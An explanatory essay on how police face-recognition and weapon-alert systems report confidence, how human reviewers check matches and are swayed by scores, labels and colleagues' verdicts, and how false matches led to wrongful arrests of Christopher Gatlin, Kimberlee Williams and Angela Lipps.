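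In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that the algorithm used to search about 19 million custody photographs was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They raised the threshold for a possible match, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that returned one from 56 to 14 percent. The chiefs reversed the change the following month after police forces complained, as Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

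We can't tell from those percentages whether the reversal was right, because they don't show how many of the lost matches were correct. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of later tests says that trained staff and an investigator must compare the photographs and look for other evidence. If they do, a lenient threshold is defensible, since a match leads only to a closer look. But the risk to innocent people differed by race. When the person searched for was not in the gallery, the algorithm still returned a match in 5.5 percent of searches for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people, according to Quinn, in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. The Home Office says it has bought a replacement that can run at settings without significant differences between groups.

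### Checking before an armed response

Missing a real gun in a school could be catastrophic. If responding to a real gunman does 49 times as much good as a mistaken armed response does harm, the rule gives a threshold of 1 in 50, or 2 percent. By that reasoning, police should send armed officers to confront people even if 98 percent of the alerts are false.

The arithmetic is correct, but it compares an armed response only with doing nothing. A third option is to have someone check the video first. Suppose we score a mistaken armed response at −100, a correct one at +4,900 and each video check at −1. Suppose also that the person checking recognises 95 percent of real guns and mistakes 5 percent of harmless objects for guns, and that the delay reduces the benefit of a correct response by 5 percent.

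Out of 100 alerts, two are for real guns. Confronting people every time gains 9,800 units from those two and loses 9,800 on the 98 false alerts, so police do no better than if they ignored every alert. Making a quick check first gains about 8,250 units overall, because fewer than five of the 98 innocent people face armed officers. With these figures, immediate confrontation beats a quick check only when the alert has at least a 16 percent chance of being right.

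A slow check is less attractive, but even if the delay halved the benefit of a correct response, the break-even point would be 3.5 percent, still above the 2 percent in the objection. Officers can also drive towards the school while somebody looks at the video, so the check may cause no delay. The argument for skipping the check is strong only when nobody can see the video, or when the person looking is little better than the software.

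### When people stop answering alarms

Setting a low threshold to avoid misses can cause other misses, because people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey write that operators commonly either ignore the alarms, which is dangerous, or check every one, which takes time from other work.

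A graded alarm might reduce the problem by showing how likely each alert is to be right. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz had people do a tracking task while watching a display of four numbers for a signal. A simulated monitoring system alerted them to how likely a signal was. The researchers found that automated monitoring can improve performance on both tasks and that graded alerts don't necessarily demand more attention.

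Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared alarm systems with different numbers of grades in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. Forty-four students ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while deciding whether to repair containers that an alarm had flagged. Each wrong decision about a container cost them four cents. All the systems flagged 68 of 100 containers, and 43 percent of those alerts were right.

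With a plain red alarm, the students answered 38 of the 68 alerts. With two grades, they answered all 16 red alarms, 88 percent of which were right, but only 12 of the 52 yellow ones, 29 percent of which were right. With three grades, they answered all 16 red alarms, 12 of 18 amber ones and one of 34 yellow ones. Grading reduced needless repairs, and the students made the fewest mistakes with three grades. But grading did not significantly reduce the number of faults they missed. With two grades, about half the real faults were among the yellow alarms, which the students mostly ignored.

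That result matters for police because missing a gun is far worse than missing a container. If half of all real guns set off only a yellow alert, and reviewers learned to ignore yellow alerts, they would miss those guns, and the grades would make ignoring them look like a reasonable decision.

A simpler remedy may work as well. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020), in *Do we really need more stages?*, found that a plain alarm with a strict threshold and an alarm with three grades both improved people's decisions. With the strict alarm, people and machine together missed the fewest events, even though the machine alone missed more, apparently because people responded to more of its alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect*, studied cockpit alerts about nearby aircraft and found no benefit from adding a grade, but they also found that alerts prone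 to misses hurt performance. That counts against a strict threshold and can justify accepting more false alarms.

The cry-wolf effect isn't universal. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites driving experiments in which compliance stayed about the same when the false alarm rate changed. Its own participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings. Police also differ from students repairing containers, because an officer sent to a possible gunman can rarely refuse to go. Alert fatigue might instead make officers drive more slowly or look around less carefully on arrival, which a count of answered alerts would miss.

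Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey report in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* that giving people a way to check an alarm also counters the effect. The quick look at the video therefore has a second advantage, because reviewers who can see why an alert was false have less reason to dismiss the next one.

### Ways of stating confidence

| Format | Example | Main weakness |
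|---|---|---|
| Binary alert | "Gun detected" | Strong and weak alerts look the same |
| Percentage | "35 percent" | Correct only for one gallery, image quality and base rate |
| Ranked list | Eight faces, the most similar first | Somebody comes top even if the culprit isn't in the gallery |
| Verbal scale | "Strong support" | The words have no agreed meaning |
| Graded alarm | Red, amber or yellow | People may ignore the lowest grade |
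| Likelihood ratio | "900,000 times more probable if he is the robber" | People misjudge its strength or take it for the odds of guilt |
| Past results | "Of 100 matches like this, 35 were right" | Requires good outcome records |

A percentage or a high place on a list can also sway the reviewer who is supposed to check the match independently.

Forensic face examiners often use verbal scales, but the same words can mean different things on different scales. "Much more probable" means a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 on a scale based on European guidance, but 100 to 1,000 in guidance from the British forensic regulator.

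Examiners also tend to choose words that are too strong. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, reanalysed tests in which many examiners had judged the same pairs of faces. They calculated the strength of the evidence in each pair from the spread of answers to matching and non-matching pairs. In the European tests, the strongest pair had a likelihood ratio of about 50, but 32 of 60 examiners said it gave "extremely strong support" for the faces being the same person. Another pair showed two different people, but 20 of 60 examiners reported at least weak support for their being the same person.

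Some of these tests were deliberately difficult, and the calculation pools results from many examiners, so a good examiner with a clear image could provide stronger evidence. The ratios reached 506 in other tests, which is still below the 1,000 needed for "strong support" on one widely used scale.

Numbers avoid the ambiguity, but people misread them too. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 papers on how people without forensic training understand these ratios. Many of the studies asked participants for the odds before and after they saw the evidence. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the ratio they effectively used. When an expert gave a ratio of one million, the median participant often behaved as if it were less than ten. People also seemed to sort ratios into two classes, weak and strong, with the boundary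 between 100 and 450.

In one study, 64 percent of participants who read that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support for guilt mistook it for evidence of innocence. When participants saw the ratio as a number instead, 13 percent made this mistake.

The prosecutor's fallacy is mistaking the likelihood ratio for the odds of guilt. A detective who made this mistake with the invented match would put the odds that the man is the robber at 900,000 to 1, when they are 0.54 to 1. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed participants a video of an expert's testimony, with or without an explanation of what the ratio meant. Among participants whose starting odds allowed the fallacy to be detected, 13 percent of those who heard the explanation seemed to commit it, compared with 17 percent of those who didn't. Only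 3 percent of those who heard the explanation updated their odds correctly, compared with under 1 percent of those who didn't. A sentence of explanation on an alert is unlikely to work better.

People understand counts of past results more easily than likelihood ratios. Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022), in *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, told 738 people about a fingerprint in a murder case. Some read a likelihood ratio, and others read how many of 100 matching and 100 non-matching pairs examiners had judged correctly. The second group's opinions followed the strength of the evidence much more closely. In a second experiment, people who read only that the ratio was 5.5 million gave an average chance of 84 percent that the print was the defendant's. When they also read that examiners were right only 63 percent of the time,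 the average fell to 66 percent.

*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* describes a 2025 trial in which 329 people judged a medical test. Participants found likelihood ratios harder to understand than counts, yet the ratios made them think the test was more accurate. This makes likelihood ratios a poor choice for an alert that may send out armed officers.

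The format may matter less when people have more to read. *Current state* reports that Bali and Martire gave participants a whole expert report and found no significant difference between ratios, words and plain conclusions. But police rarely have a whole report when an alert arrives, and most of these studies tested potential jurors rather than officers.

A likelihood ratio is still the right figure for an analyst who has to combine a match with other evidence. A count would be more useful to a detective deciding what to do next, such as "of the last 100 matches from stills this blurred in this gallery, three were right". The maker cannot supply this count, so the department has to keep the records needed to calculate it.

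## Reviewing an alert before it is passed on

A human check improves alerts only if the reviewer passes a larger share of the right ones than of the wrong ones. It multiplies the odds that an alert is right by:

share of true alerts passed ÷ share of false alerts passed

Suppose the detective in the invented robbery sends every match to a reviewer, who passes 90 percent of the true matches and 50 percent of the false ones. The review multiplies the odds that a match is right, initially 0.54 to 1, by 1.8, so 49 percent of the passed matches are right, up from 35 percent before review. Now suppose the reviewer also sees the software's similarity score and, swayed by high scores, passes 80 percent of the false matches. Then only 38 percent of the passed matches are right. If the reviewer passed everything, the figure would stay at 35 percent, but the case file would still list each match as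 confirmed by a person.

### Measuring a reviewer

Psychologists describe this kind of judgement with two numbers from signal detection theory. Each pair of photographs gives the reviewer some impression of likeness. Two pictures of one person usually give a stronger impression than pictures of two people, but the ranges overlap. The reviewer answers "match" when the impression is stronger than some personal cut-off. The number d′ ("d prime") measures how well the reviewer can tell the two kinds of pair apart, and c measures where the cut-off lies:

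d′ = z(share of true matches passed) − z(share of false matches passed)

c = −½ × [z(share of true matches passed) + z(share of false matches passed)]

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. For the invented reviewer, z is 1.28 for the true matches and 0 for the false ones, so d′ is 1.28 and c is −0.64. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell true matches from false ones at all. c is negative when the reviewer is inclined to answer "match" and positive when the reviewer is reluctant to.

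A reviewer with the same d′ but a c of 0.5 would pass 56 percent of the true matches and 13 percent of the false ones. About 70 percent of the matches passed would be right, but over 100 searches the police would keep 30 of the 54 true matches instead of 49. As with the software's threshold, the better cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Instructions can change c, but raising d′ takes better pictures, more time or better reviewers.

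### How often people catch false matches

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested people on mistakes made by real software. They ran four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on good portraits of 2,087 people and looked for pairs of different people who scored high enough to count as a match. They sorted these false matches into three bands by the strictest threshold each pair would pass.

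The 801 volunteers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, including three false matches from each band and three true matches. They rated each pair on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. They had no time limit and did not see the software's score or verdict. They passed 67 percent of the true matches.

| False match rate at the band's thresholds | False matches passed | d′ | c |
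|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

Even untrained people caught about four in five of the hardest false matches. The paper's discussion overstates the effect of strictness by describing detection as falling by more than half. Detection fell from 91.5 to 79 percent, while mistakes more than doubled.

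A strict threshold removes the obvious false matches and leaves the lookalikes, which are harder for reviewers to catch. That isn't a reason to loosen the threshold, because a strict one can still let fewer false matches through overall. In a million comparisons of different people, a false match rate of one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who passed 8.5 percent of them would let 85 through. A rate of one in 100,000 produces ten, so at most ten would get through. But a department shouldn't assume that reviewers who do well on easy pairs will catch the few false matches that remain.

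The choice of software also affected how often volunteers missed errors. In the strictest band, the reported d′ and c imply that volunteers passed about 17 percent of the false matches from two of the algorithms and 29 percent of those from another. Edakoth and colleagues recommend that buyers consider how well people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, which ordinary accuracy tests don't measure.

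These figures probably overstate how well reviewers would do with crime-scene pictures, because every photograph was sharp, well lit and taken from the front. The volunteers may also have answered "different" more readily because nine of their 12 pairs were false matches. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately used the highest-scoring pairs in each band. With the volunteers' pass rates in the strictest band, 63 percent of the invented detective's remaining matches would be right after the check, but the check would also reject a third of the true ones. His threshold is even stricter and his picture comes from a shop camera, so it is reasonable to assume that a reviewer would pass half the false matches, although that rate hasn't been measured.

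Reviewers did about as badly in some early live trials. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, observed six Metropolitan Police deployments in 2018 and 2019. Of the 42 alerts they analysed, reviewers rejected 16 and judged 26 credible enough to act on. Officers lost four of those people in the crowd, and identity checks showed that 14 of the other 22 had been wrongly matched. If all 16 rejected alerts were false, reviewers had let through 14 of 30 false alerts, or nearly half. False alerts have since become much rarer, but that doesn't show whether reviewers have become better at spotting them.

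Experience in the job doesn't guarantee skill. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers accepted 14 percent of "fraudulent" photographs when comparing them with a person in front of them. They were no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to their training or years of service. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists of candidates that an algorithm had picked from a large passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the searches for adults, and passport officers who used the system every day again did no better than students.

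Specialist facial examiners do reliably better than novices, but many police searches never reach a specialist. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, cite an official finding that only 5 percent of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training. A department would learn more about its reviewers' skill by testing them than by counting their courses or years of service.

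### How a score or verdict sways the reviewer

A reviewer who sees an alert already knows that the software found a match. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, studied the effect of such a suggestion by labelling each pair of faces as one person or two. Across three experiments, people made more mistakes when the label was wrong.

The researchers suspected that the labels drew attention away from the faces, which should lower d′. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested this with 343 volunteers, who judged 12 pairs with or without labels. Volunteers wrongly accepted 25 percent of the pairs showing different people as matches when the label was "same person", 17 percent when it was "different people" and 19 percent when there was no label. The differences in d′ were small enough to be due to chance,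 but c changed from 0.27 with the "different" label to 0.05 with the "same" label. With the "same" label, volunteers could still see the differences between the faces, but they needed less likeness to accept a match. Labels said to come from another person influenced them as much as labels said to come from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than a computer's.

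With the unlabelled pass rates from that experiment, about 67 percent of the invented detective's matches would be right after the check, compared with 61 percent with a "same person" label. This drop is smaller than the one in the running example, which assumes a much larger rise in false passes. The example also assumes that the score doesn't help the reviewer accept more true matches. If the score changed only c, the reviewer would pass 98 percent of the true matches, and 40 percent of the passed matches would be right, instead of 38 percent.

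Stewart and Kukucka tested scores and background information on candidate lists like those that police receive. Their 149 participants compared a picture of a robber with three candidates, all of them presumably innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly gave the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated how much each candidate looked like the robber on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average ratings were 4.21 for the candidate with the top score, 3.58 for the next and 3.20 for the lowest. But the scores made no difference to which man they chose. The 110 people who picked somebody split almost exactly evenly among the three scores.

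In the other task, each candidate came with a random piece of biography. One had been convicted of similar crimes, one had been in prison when the robbery happened, and one had served in the US Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51 percent chose the man with the convictions, 26 percent the man in prison and 23 percent the former coastguard. The man in prison had a perfect alibi, but participants may have noticed only that he was a prisoner.

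The faces in the score task were white and those in the biography task were Black. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to compare, so the difference between the tasks' results doesn't prove that a criminal record sways people more than a score. Participants were also careless, and only 14 percent made fewer than two errors when asked afterwards which of six statements about the candidates were true. Stewart and Kukucka argue that inattention weakens such effects, so the biases could be larger among people who read the screen properly.

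The reviewer's task is to judge whether two photographs show the same person, and a criminal record has no bearing on how alike the faces look. A man with robbery convictions may be more likely to have committed this robbery, but that is for the detective to consider when weighing all the evidence. If the record influences the reviewer's answer, the detective may count it twice, once as a record and again as part of an apparently independent match. A real similarity score, unlike the random scores in the experiment, is evidence of likeness, but the software has already used it to select the candidate.

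Trained examiners can also be biased. In a 2012 experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, Itiel Dror and colleagues shuffled the candidates from fingerprint database searches before examiners saw the list. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. In an earlier study, fingerprint examiners reversed 17 percent of their own past judgements when they believed that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

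The algorithm's suggestion probably influences reviewers most when the image is poor. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found that masks made reviewers less accurate and more inclined to follow the algorithm, but left them just as confident. Reviewers may therefore not notice that they are relying on the algorithm, and asking how sure they are won't necessarily reveal it.

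### When false alerts are rare

Reviewers of London's live alerts could go for weeks without seeing a false one, since by the police force's count only about one alert in 170 was false in 2026. People who search for rare things tend to miss them. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people missed nearly half of the mismatched faces when 10 percent of pairs were mismatched, but only a quarter of them when 50 percent were.

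Their own experiments used 160 pairs of male faces, of which 16 showed different men. Participants from London judged each pair alone and then again with help from a real algorithm. They knew that about 10 percent of the pairs were mismatches and that the algorithm had been over 99.9 percent accurate in similar tests. One group of 54 saw the algorithm's similarity score, rescaled so that anything above 0.5 meant a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

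Help from the algorithm raised d′ by about the same amount in people who saw its scores and people who saw only its verdicts. But those who saw only verdicts became readier to answer "match" within the first quarter of the test, and so made more mistakes on the mismatched pairs. Those who saw scores changed their confidence less when the score was close to the threshold, while those who saw verdicts became equally confident about clear and borderline cases.

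This experiment doesn't necessarily contradict the case for hiding scores, because both groups received a machine judgement. It shows that a score is better than a bare verdict, but it doesn't show that a score is better than no machine judgement at all. The algorithm also got every pair right, so the experiment couldn't test whether a score helps people catch the machine's mistakes. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reviews that study and two others, and reports that similarity scores did not reduce reliance on wrong advice in any of them.

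### Overruling a better machine

Showing reviewers the software's answer usually makes them more accurate, which is the strongest argument for doing it. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed pairs of faces to 129 people for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw a verdict from a simulated system that was right 92.3 percent of the time, and could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 percent.

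The system alone would have scored 92.3 percent, so people made the final decisions worse by overruling it. Even in Mueller and colleagues' experiments, where the algorithm was perfect and people knew how accurate it had been, nobody scored 100 percent. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) describe the same pattern in their earlier work, where people overturned correct decisions or failed to correct wrong ones.

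If reviewers in London had passed 90 percent of true alerts and half of false ones, like the reviewer in the running example, they would have rejected about 286 correct alerts in 2026 to stop eight or nine false ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistaken stop does. Reviewers have far more reason to overrule the software in the invented search of a million faces, where nearly two-thirds of the matches are wrong.

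Average accuracy is also a poor measure of a safeguard meant to catch the system's mistakes. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, seeing the system's answer when it was wrong reduced people's accuracy by 31 to 45 percent relative to its starting level, depending on how long they had seen the faces. People who had been guessing switched to the system's answer on 30 percent of trials when it was right and 33 percent when it was wrong. Those who had been certain switched on about 7 percent of trials in both cases. People sensibly followed the system when they were unsure, but they couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

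This matters more when alerts must be reviewed quickly. In the experiment, participants changed their answers on 17.7 percent of trials after a two-second look and 14.8 percent after a ten-second look. They did not clearly accept more of the system's wrong verdicts when they had less time, but the system made only two mistakes at each speed, too few to rule out an increase.

Some people can improve on a good algorithm's results. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 30 of 94 participants working without help scored higher than the algorithm, which was about 93 percent accurate. A person and a machine can also judge separately and have their answers combined by a formula. In an earlier study that Kokje and colleagues describe, combining the judgements of one facial examiner and an algorithm in this way gave perfect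 accuracy. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) compares combining a machine's judgements with everyone's and combining them only with those of people whom a rule predicts will help. Such a rule is useful because a weak reviewer can make a strong algorithm's results worse.

### What a second reviewer adds

When several people check a match in turn, as in New York, the value of each extra check depends on whether later reviewers know what earlier ones decided.

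Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, tested how knowing someone else's verdict affects a person's own judgement. Their 195 participants watched five-second videos of a man walking down a corridor and then judged whether a photograph showed the same man. Before seeing the photograph, they read that a "super-recogniser", someone with exceptional skill at recognising faces, had called it a match, had rejected it or had not seen it. The super-recogniser was fictional, and the verdict was as likely to be wrong as right.

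When the photograph showed a different man, participants wrongly accepted it about 25 percent of the time after reading that it matched, 21 percent with no verdict and 17 percent after reading that it did not match. When the photograph showed the right man, a false report that an expert had rejected him cut correct acceptances from about 82 to 75 percent. The mistaken rejection therefore reduced accuracy by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 4 for the mistaken match, and the 4-point difference could be chance.

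Sharper video made people more accurate overall but did not significantly reduce the bias. People who scored better on a test of face memory were not significantly less biased either, but this is weak evidence about super-recognisers because only one participant qualified as one.

Curley and colleagues point out that when a second examiner knows the first one's verdict, their conclusions are no longer separate pieces of evidence. A jury that hears two examiners agree, or a detective who receives a match with two signatures, may not realise this.

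In the running example, 49 percent of the matches that pass the first reviewer are right. If a second reviewer, working independently of the first, passes 90 percent of the true matches and 50 percent of the false ones, that share rises to 64 percent. But if the second reviewer knows that a colleague has approved each match, and so passes 98 percent of the true ones and 90 percent of the false ones, the share rises only to 51 percent.

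Two reviewers aren't fully independent even if the second doesn't see the first's verdict, because the same lookalikes tend to fool both. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, separate groups of people rated the mismatched pairs very similarly, with correlations of about 0.9, but the human ratings agreed much less closely with the algorithm's scores. If a second reviewer who doesn't know the verdict checks the matches the first one passed, and passes 95 percent of the true ones and 70 percent of the false ones, 57 percent of the remaining matches are right.

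| Invented check, per 100 searches | True matches left | False matches left | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 54 | 100 | 35% |
| One reviewer, no score shown | 49 | 50 | 49% |
| One reviewer, swayed by a score | 49 | 80 | 38% |
| Second reviewer, fully independent | 44 | 25 | 64% |
| Second reviewer, verdict hidden, fooled by similar faces | 46 | 35 | 57% |
| Second reviewer who knows the first verdict | 48 | 45 | 51% |

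The second-reviewer rows start from the matches passed by one reviewer who saw no score. A legal requirement for two people to confirm a match could produce any of these results, depending on how the two reviewers work.

Even experts can make mistakes when reviewing a match. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, from a fingerprint. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* reports that the review that followed attributed the error to confirmation bias and the unusual similarity of the prints. A search of a huge database is good at finding such similar prints from innocent people. *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence* describes how small early biases can "snowball" from one stage of an investigation to the next, and cites this as a reason to keep each checker unaware of the previous result.

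### Protecting the reviewer's judgement

Researchers often recommend linear sequential unmasking, a procedure that controls the order in which an examiner receives information. The examiner first studies the crime-scene picture and writes down what it shows, such as the shape of the nose or a scar, and only then sees the candidate's photograph. This stops the examiner from reading the features of a clear portrait into a blurred still. The examiner can revise the description later but has to record each change.

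The examiner can see the software's score after recording a judgement. This doesn't guarantee a correct final answer, because participants in the time-pressure experiment judged first and still switched from right answers to wrong ones. But it does preserve a judgement made without the score. If the examiner changes "different" to "match" after seeing a score of 98, the detective and later the defence can see that the software prompted the change. The first answer should therefore stay in the file, and the detective should receive both answers.

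An experiment by Kokje and colleagues suggests that letting reviewers choose when to see the software's advice doesn't help much. Eighty people judged pairs of faces with advice that was right 92.5 percent of the time, either shown automatically or available at the press of a key. When they had to ask for it, they did so for about a quarter of the pairs, and their overall accuracy was no better than with automatic advice. They did slightly worse when the advice was right and somewhat better when it was wrong, though the second difference could be chance. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy as much when they requested it as when it was shown automatically.

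Criminal history is easier to deal with, since a reviewer comparing faces doesn't need it. The system can leave it off the reviewer's screen and send it to the detective separately. Facts that affect the comparison, such as the date of the photograph or an injury since then, should stay on the screen. If records show that the man was in prison at the time of the crime, they should go straight to the detective, who can rule him out without a face comparison.

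Shuffling the candidates removes the advantage of being first and does little harm if the reviewer looks at all of them. With hundreds of candidates, the reviewer may never reach the end, and shuffling could put the most likely face among those left unseen. The department would need to cut the list to a manageable length before shuffling it.

A reviewer also needs an easy way to answer "none of these". In 46 of every 100 invented searches, the robber is either not in the gallery or the software fails to find him, so every candidate is wrong. Stewart and Kukucka gave participants that option, and it was always the right answer, but only 25 percent chose it in the score task and 44 percent in the biography task. Offering the option is therefore not enough, and the researchers suggest reminding reviewers that the culprit may not be on the list and showing one candidate at a time, so that they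 don't just choose the closest of the group. It would also help if rejecting every face took no more paperwork than accepting one.

Telling reviewers how often the software is wrong may make them more careful. In the other 2026 experiment by Kokje and colleagues, participants saw the same algorithm's verdicts but read in some rounds that it was 95 percent accurate and in others 70 percent. When they read the lower figure, they did better on wrong verdicts and slightly worse on correct ones. If only 35 percent of a department's matches are right, its reviewers ought to know that, because the software's excellent score on visa photographs would mislead them. But the department shouldn't invent a low figure to make reviewers more careful.

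None of these measures can hide the fact that the software selected the face. A department can weaken that cue by mixing in the faces of people it knows are innocent, such as people of similar appearance who had died before the crime. If a reviewer picks one of these faces, the department knows the choice was wrong. Stewart and Kukucka, quoting an earlier comparison, liken a candidate list without such faces to "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". Nobody can tell whether a reviewer's choice from that list is a mistake.

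Planted cases also let a department measure d′ and c for its own staff. The planted false matches should be pairs that the department's software scores above the threshold in use, at the image quality reviewers usually see. Easier pairs would make the reviewers look better than they are. The department also needs to plant true matches, or it might reward a reviewer who rejects everything. Small tests give imprecise estimates. If a reviewer passes five of ten planted false matches, the reviewer's real rate of passing false matches could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent. With 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 percent.

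Such tests would be especially useful for live alerts, because they make false matches more frequent and give reviewers feedback they seldom get otherwise. The same method works for sounds and objects. A company could add recordings of fireworks to a gunshot reviewer's queue, or footage of an umbrella to a weapons reviewer's. This would help show whether reviewers who agree with a machine 90 percent of the time are judging for themselves. The system must stop every planted alert before it reaches a dispatcher, because a test that sent armed officers to a real person would put that person in danger.

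## Corroborating a face match before an arrest

In the running example, 49 percent of the matches that pass one reviewer are right. A detective who arrested every man matched this way would arrest about as many innocent men as robbers. The detective therefore needs corroborating evidence that doesn't depend on the match or the man's looks. By January 2025, eight people in the United States were known to have been wrongfully arrested after a face search. Police had no such evidence in any of the eight cases, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025).

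### Christopher Gatlin and the steered witness

In late 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform in Pagedale, near St. Louis. A camera on a parked bus filmed the attackers. After months without a suspect, Detective Matthew Shute submitted a still of one of them to a program that searches more than 250,000 local arrest photographs. A hood and a surgical mask hid much of the man's face. The program's manual specified high-quality images, but the software accepted the still and returned several names, including Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent link to the platform. At the error rates assumed earlier for a poor still, only about one in eight matches from a gallery of that size would be correct.

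Under city policy, such results were "nonscientific" and officers were not to base any decision on them alone. In August 2021, officers showed Feldman six photographs, including Gatlin's. Feldman had a brain injury from the attack and said he remembered very little. Body-camera footage shows him putting Gatlin's picture on the discard pile, pointing to another man and saying, "I want to say it's him."

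The detectives did not immediately accept that answer, and Feldman returned to Gatlin's picture as a possibility, unsure which of the two men was the attacker. Matthew Welle, a city detective, asked him about the attacker's complexion, hair and clothing. When Feldman said the man might have worn a hat or stocking cap, Welle encouraged him to put his hands on the photographs to imagine both men wearing one. Feldman then picked Gatlin. Welle said "Okay!" and had him circle and sign the photograph.

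Police had no other evidence when they filed a complaint six days later. The complaint said that Gatlin "has been identified" but did not explain how. He could not pay a $75,000 bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor during a conditional release. He thought he had been at home with his family on the day of the attack, but police did not approach him until eight months later, and he had no proof. A slow handoff gives detectives time to investigate, but it can also make it harder for an innocent suspect to prove his alibi.

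The defence got the lineup footage only after an officer mentioned it in a deposition, months after the arrest. Without it, the court would have had a signed photograph and no evidence that Feldman had first chosen someone else. Judge Brian May watched the footage in February 2024 and excluded the identification. At the same hearing, when Gatlin's lawyer questioned him, Shute said he did not believe his steps were a reliable way to identify a suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

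### Kimberlee Williams and the lost origin of a match

Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), list Gatlin among fourteen people whom American police wrongfully arrested after a false face match. The fourteenth, Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, had never been to Maryland.

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photograph. The investigator told police in Montgomery County that face recognition software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. The investigator told police in the other two counties even less, writing that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams,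 "a suspect in" the Montgomery County case.

A detective who read that message could reasonably have thought that somebody knew Williams by sight and that another police force had its own reasons to suspect her. Both statements came from the same search by an unnamed person, so treating them as two pieces of evidence would have meant counting one match twice.

The detectives compared the photographs themselves and thought the faces looked similar. According to Yu and Wessler, they did not look into an unfamiliar name on a fraudulent cheque or check where Williams had been, although social media posts tagged with her location would have placed her in Oklahoma. They also concealed the face search from the court when applying for a warrant. In a letter to police in Anne Arundel County, one of the three counties, lawyers at the ACLU (2026) wrote that the detective had relied on "the thinnest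 of leads". The ACLU represents Williams, so this is her side's account.

In June 2021, Williams went with her daughter to deliver food to a military base in Oklahoma. Security staff ran a routine identity check, found the Maryland warrants and detained her. She spent six months in jail in Oklahoma and Maryland before prosecutors dropped the last charges.

### Angela Lipps and the warrant from North Dakota

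In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in North Dakota. Investigators in Fargo ran a face search, which returned Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, as a possible match. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint that July while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, where she faced eight felony charges.

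She got out on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she was more than 1,200 miles away when the thefts happened. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog.

Officers who serve a warrant know that a judge has found probable cause, but they may not know how strong the evidence is. The marshals in Tennessee were poorly placed to question a face search in Fargo. Any check on the match had to happen before the detective asked for the warrant.

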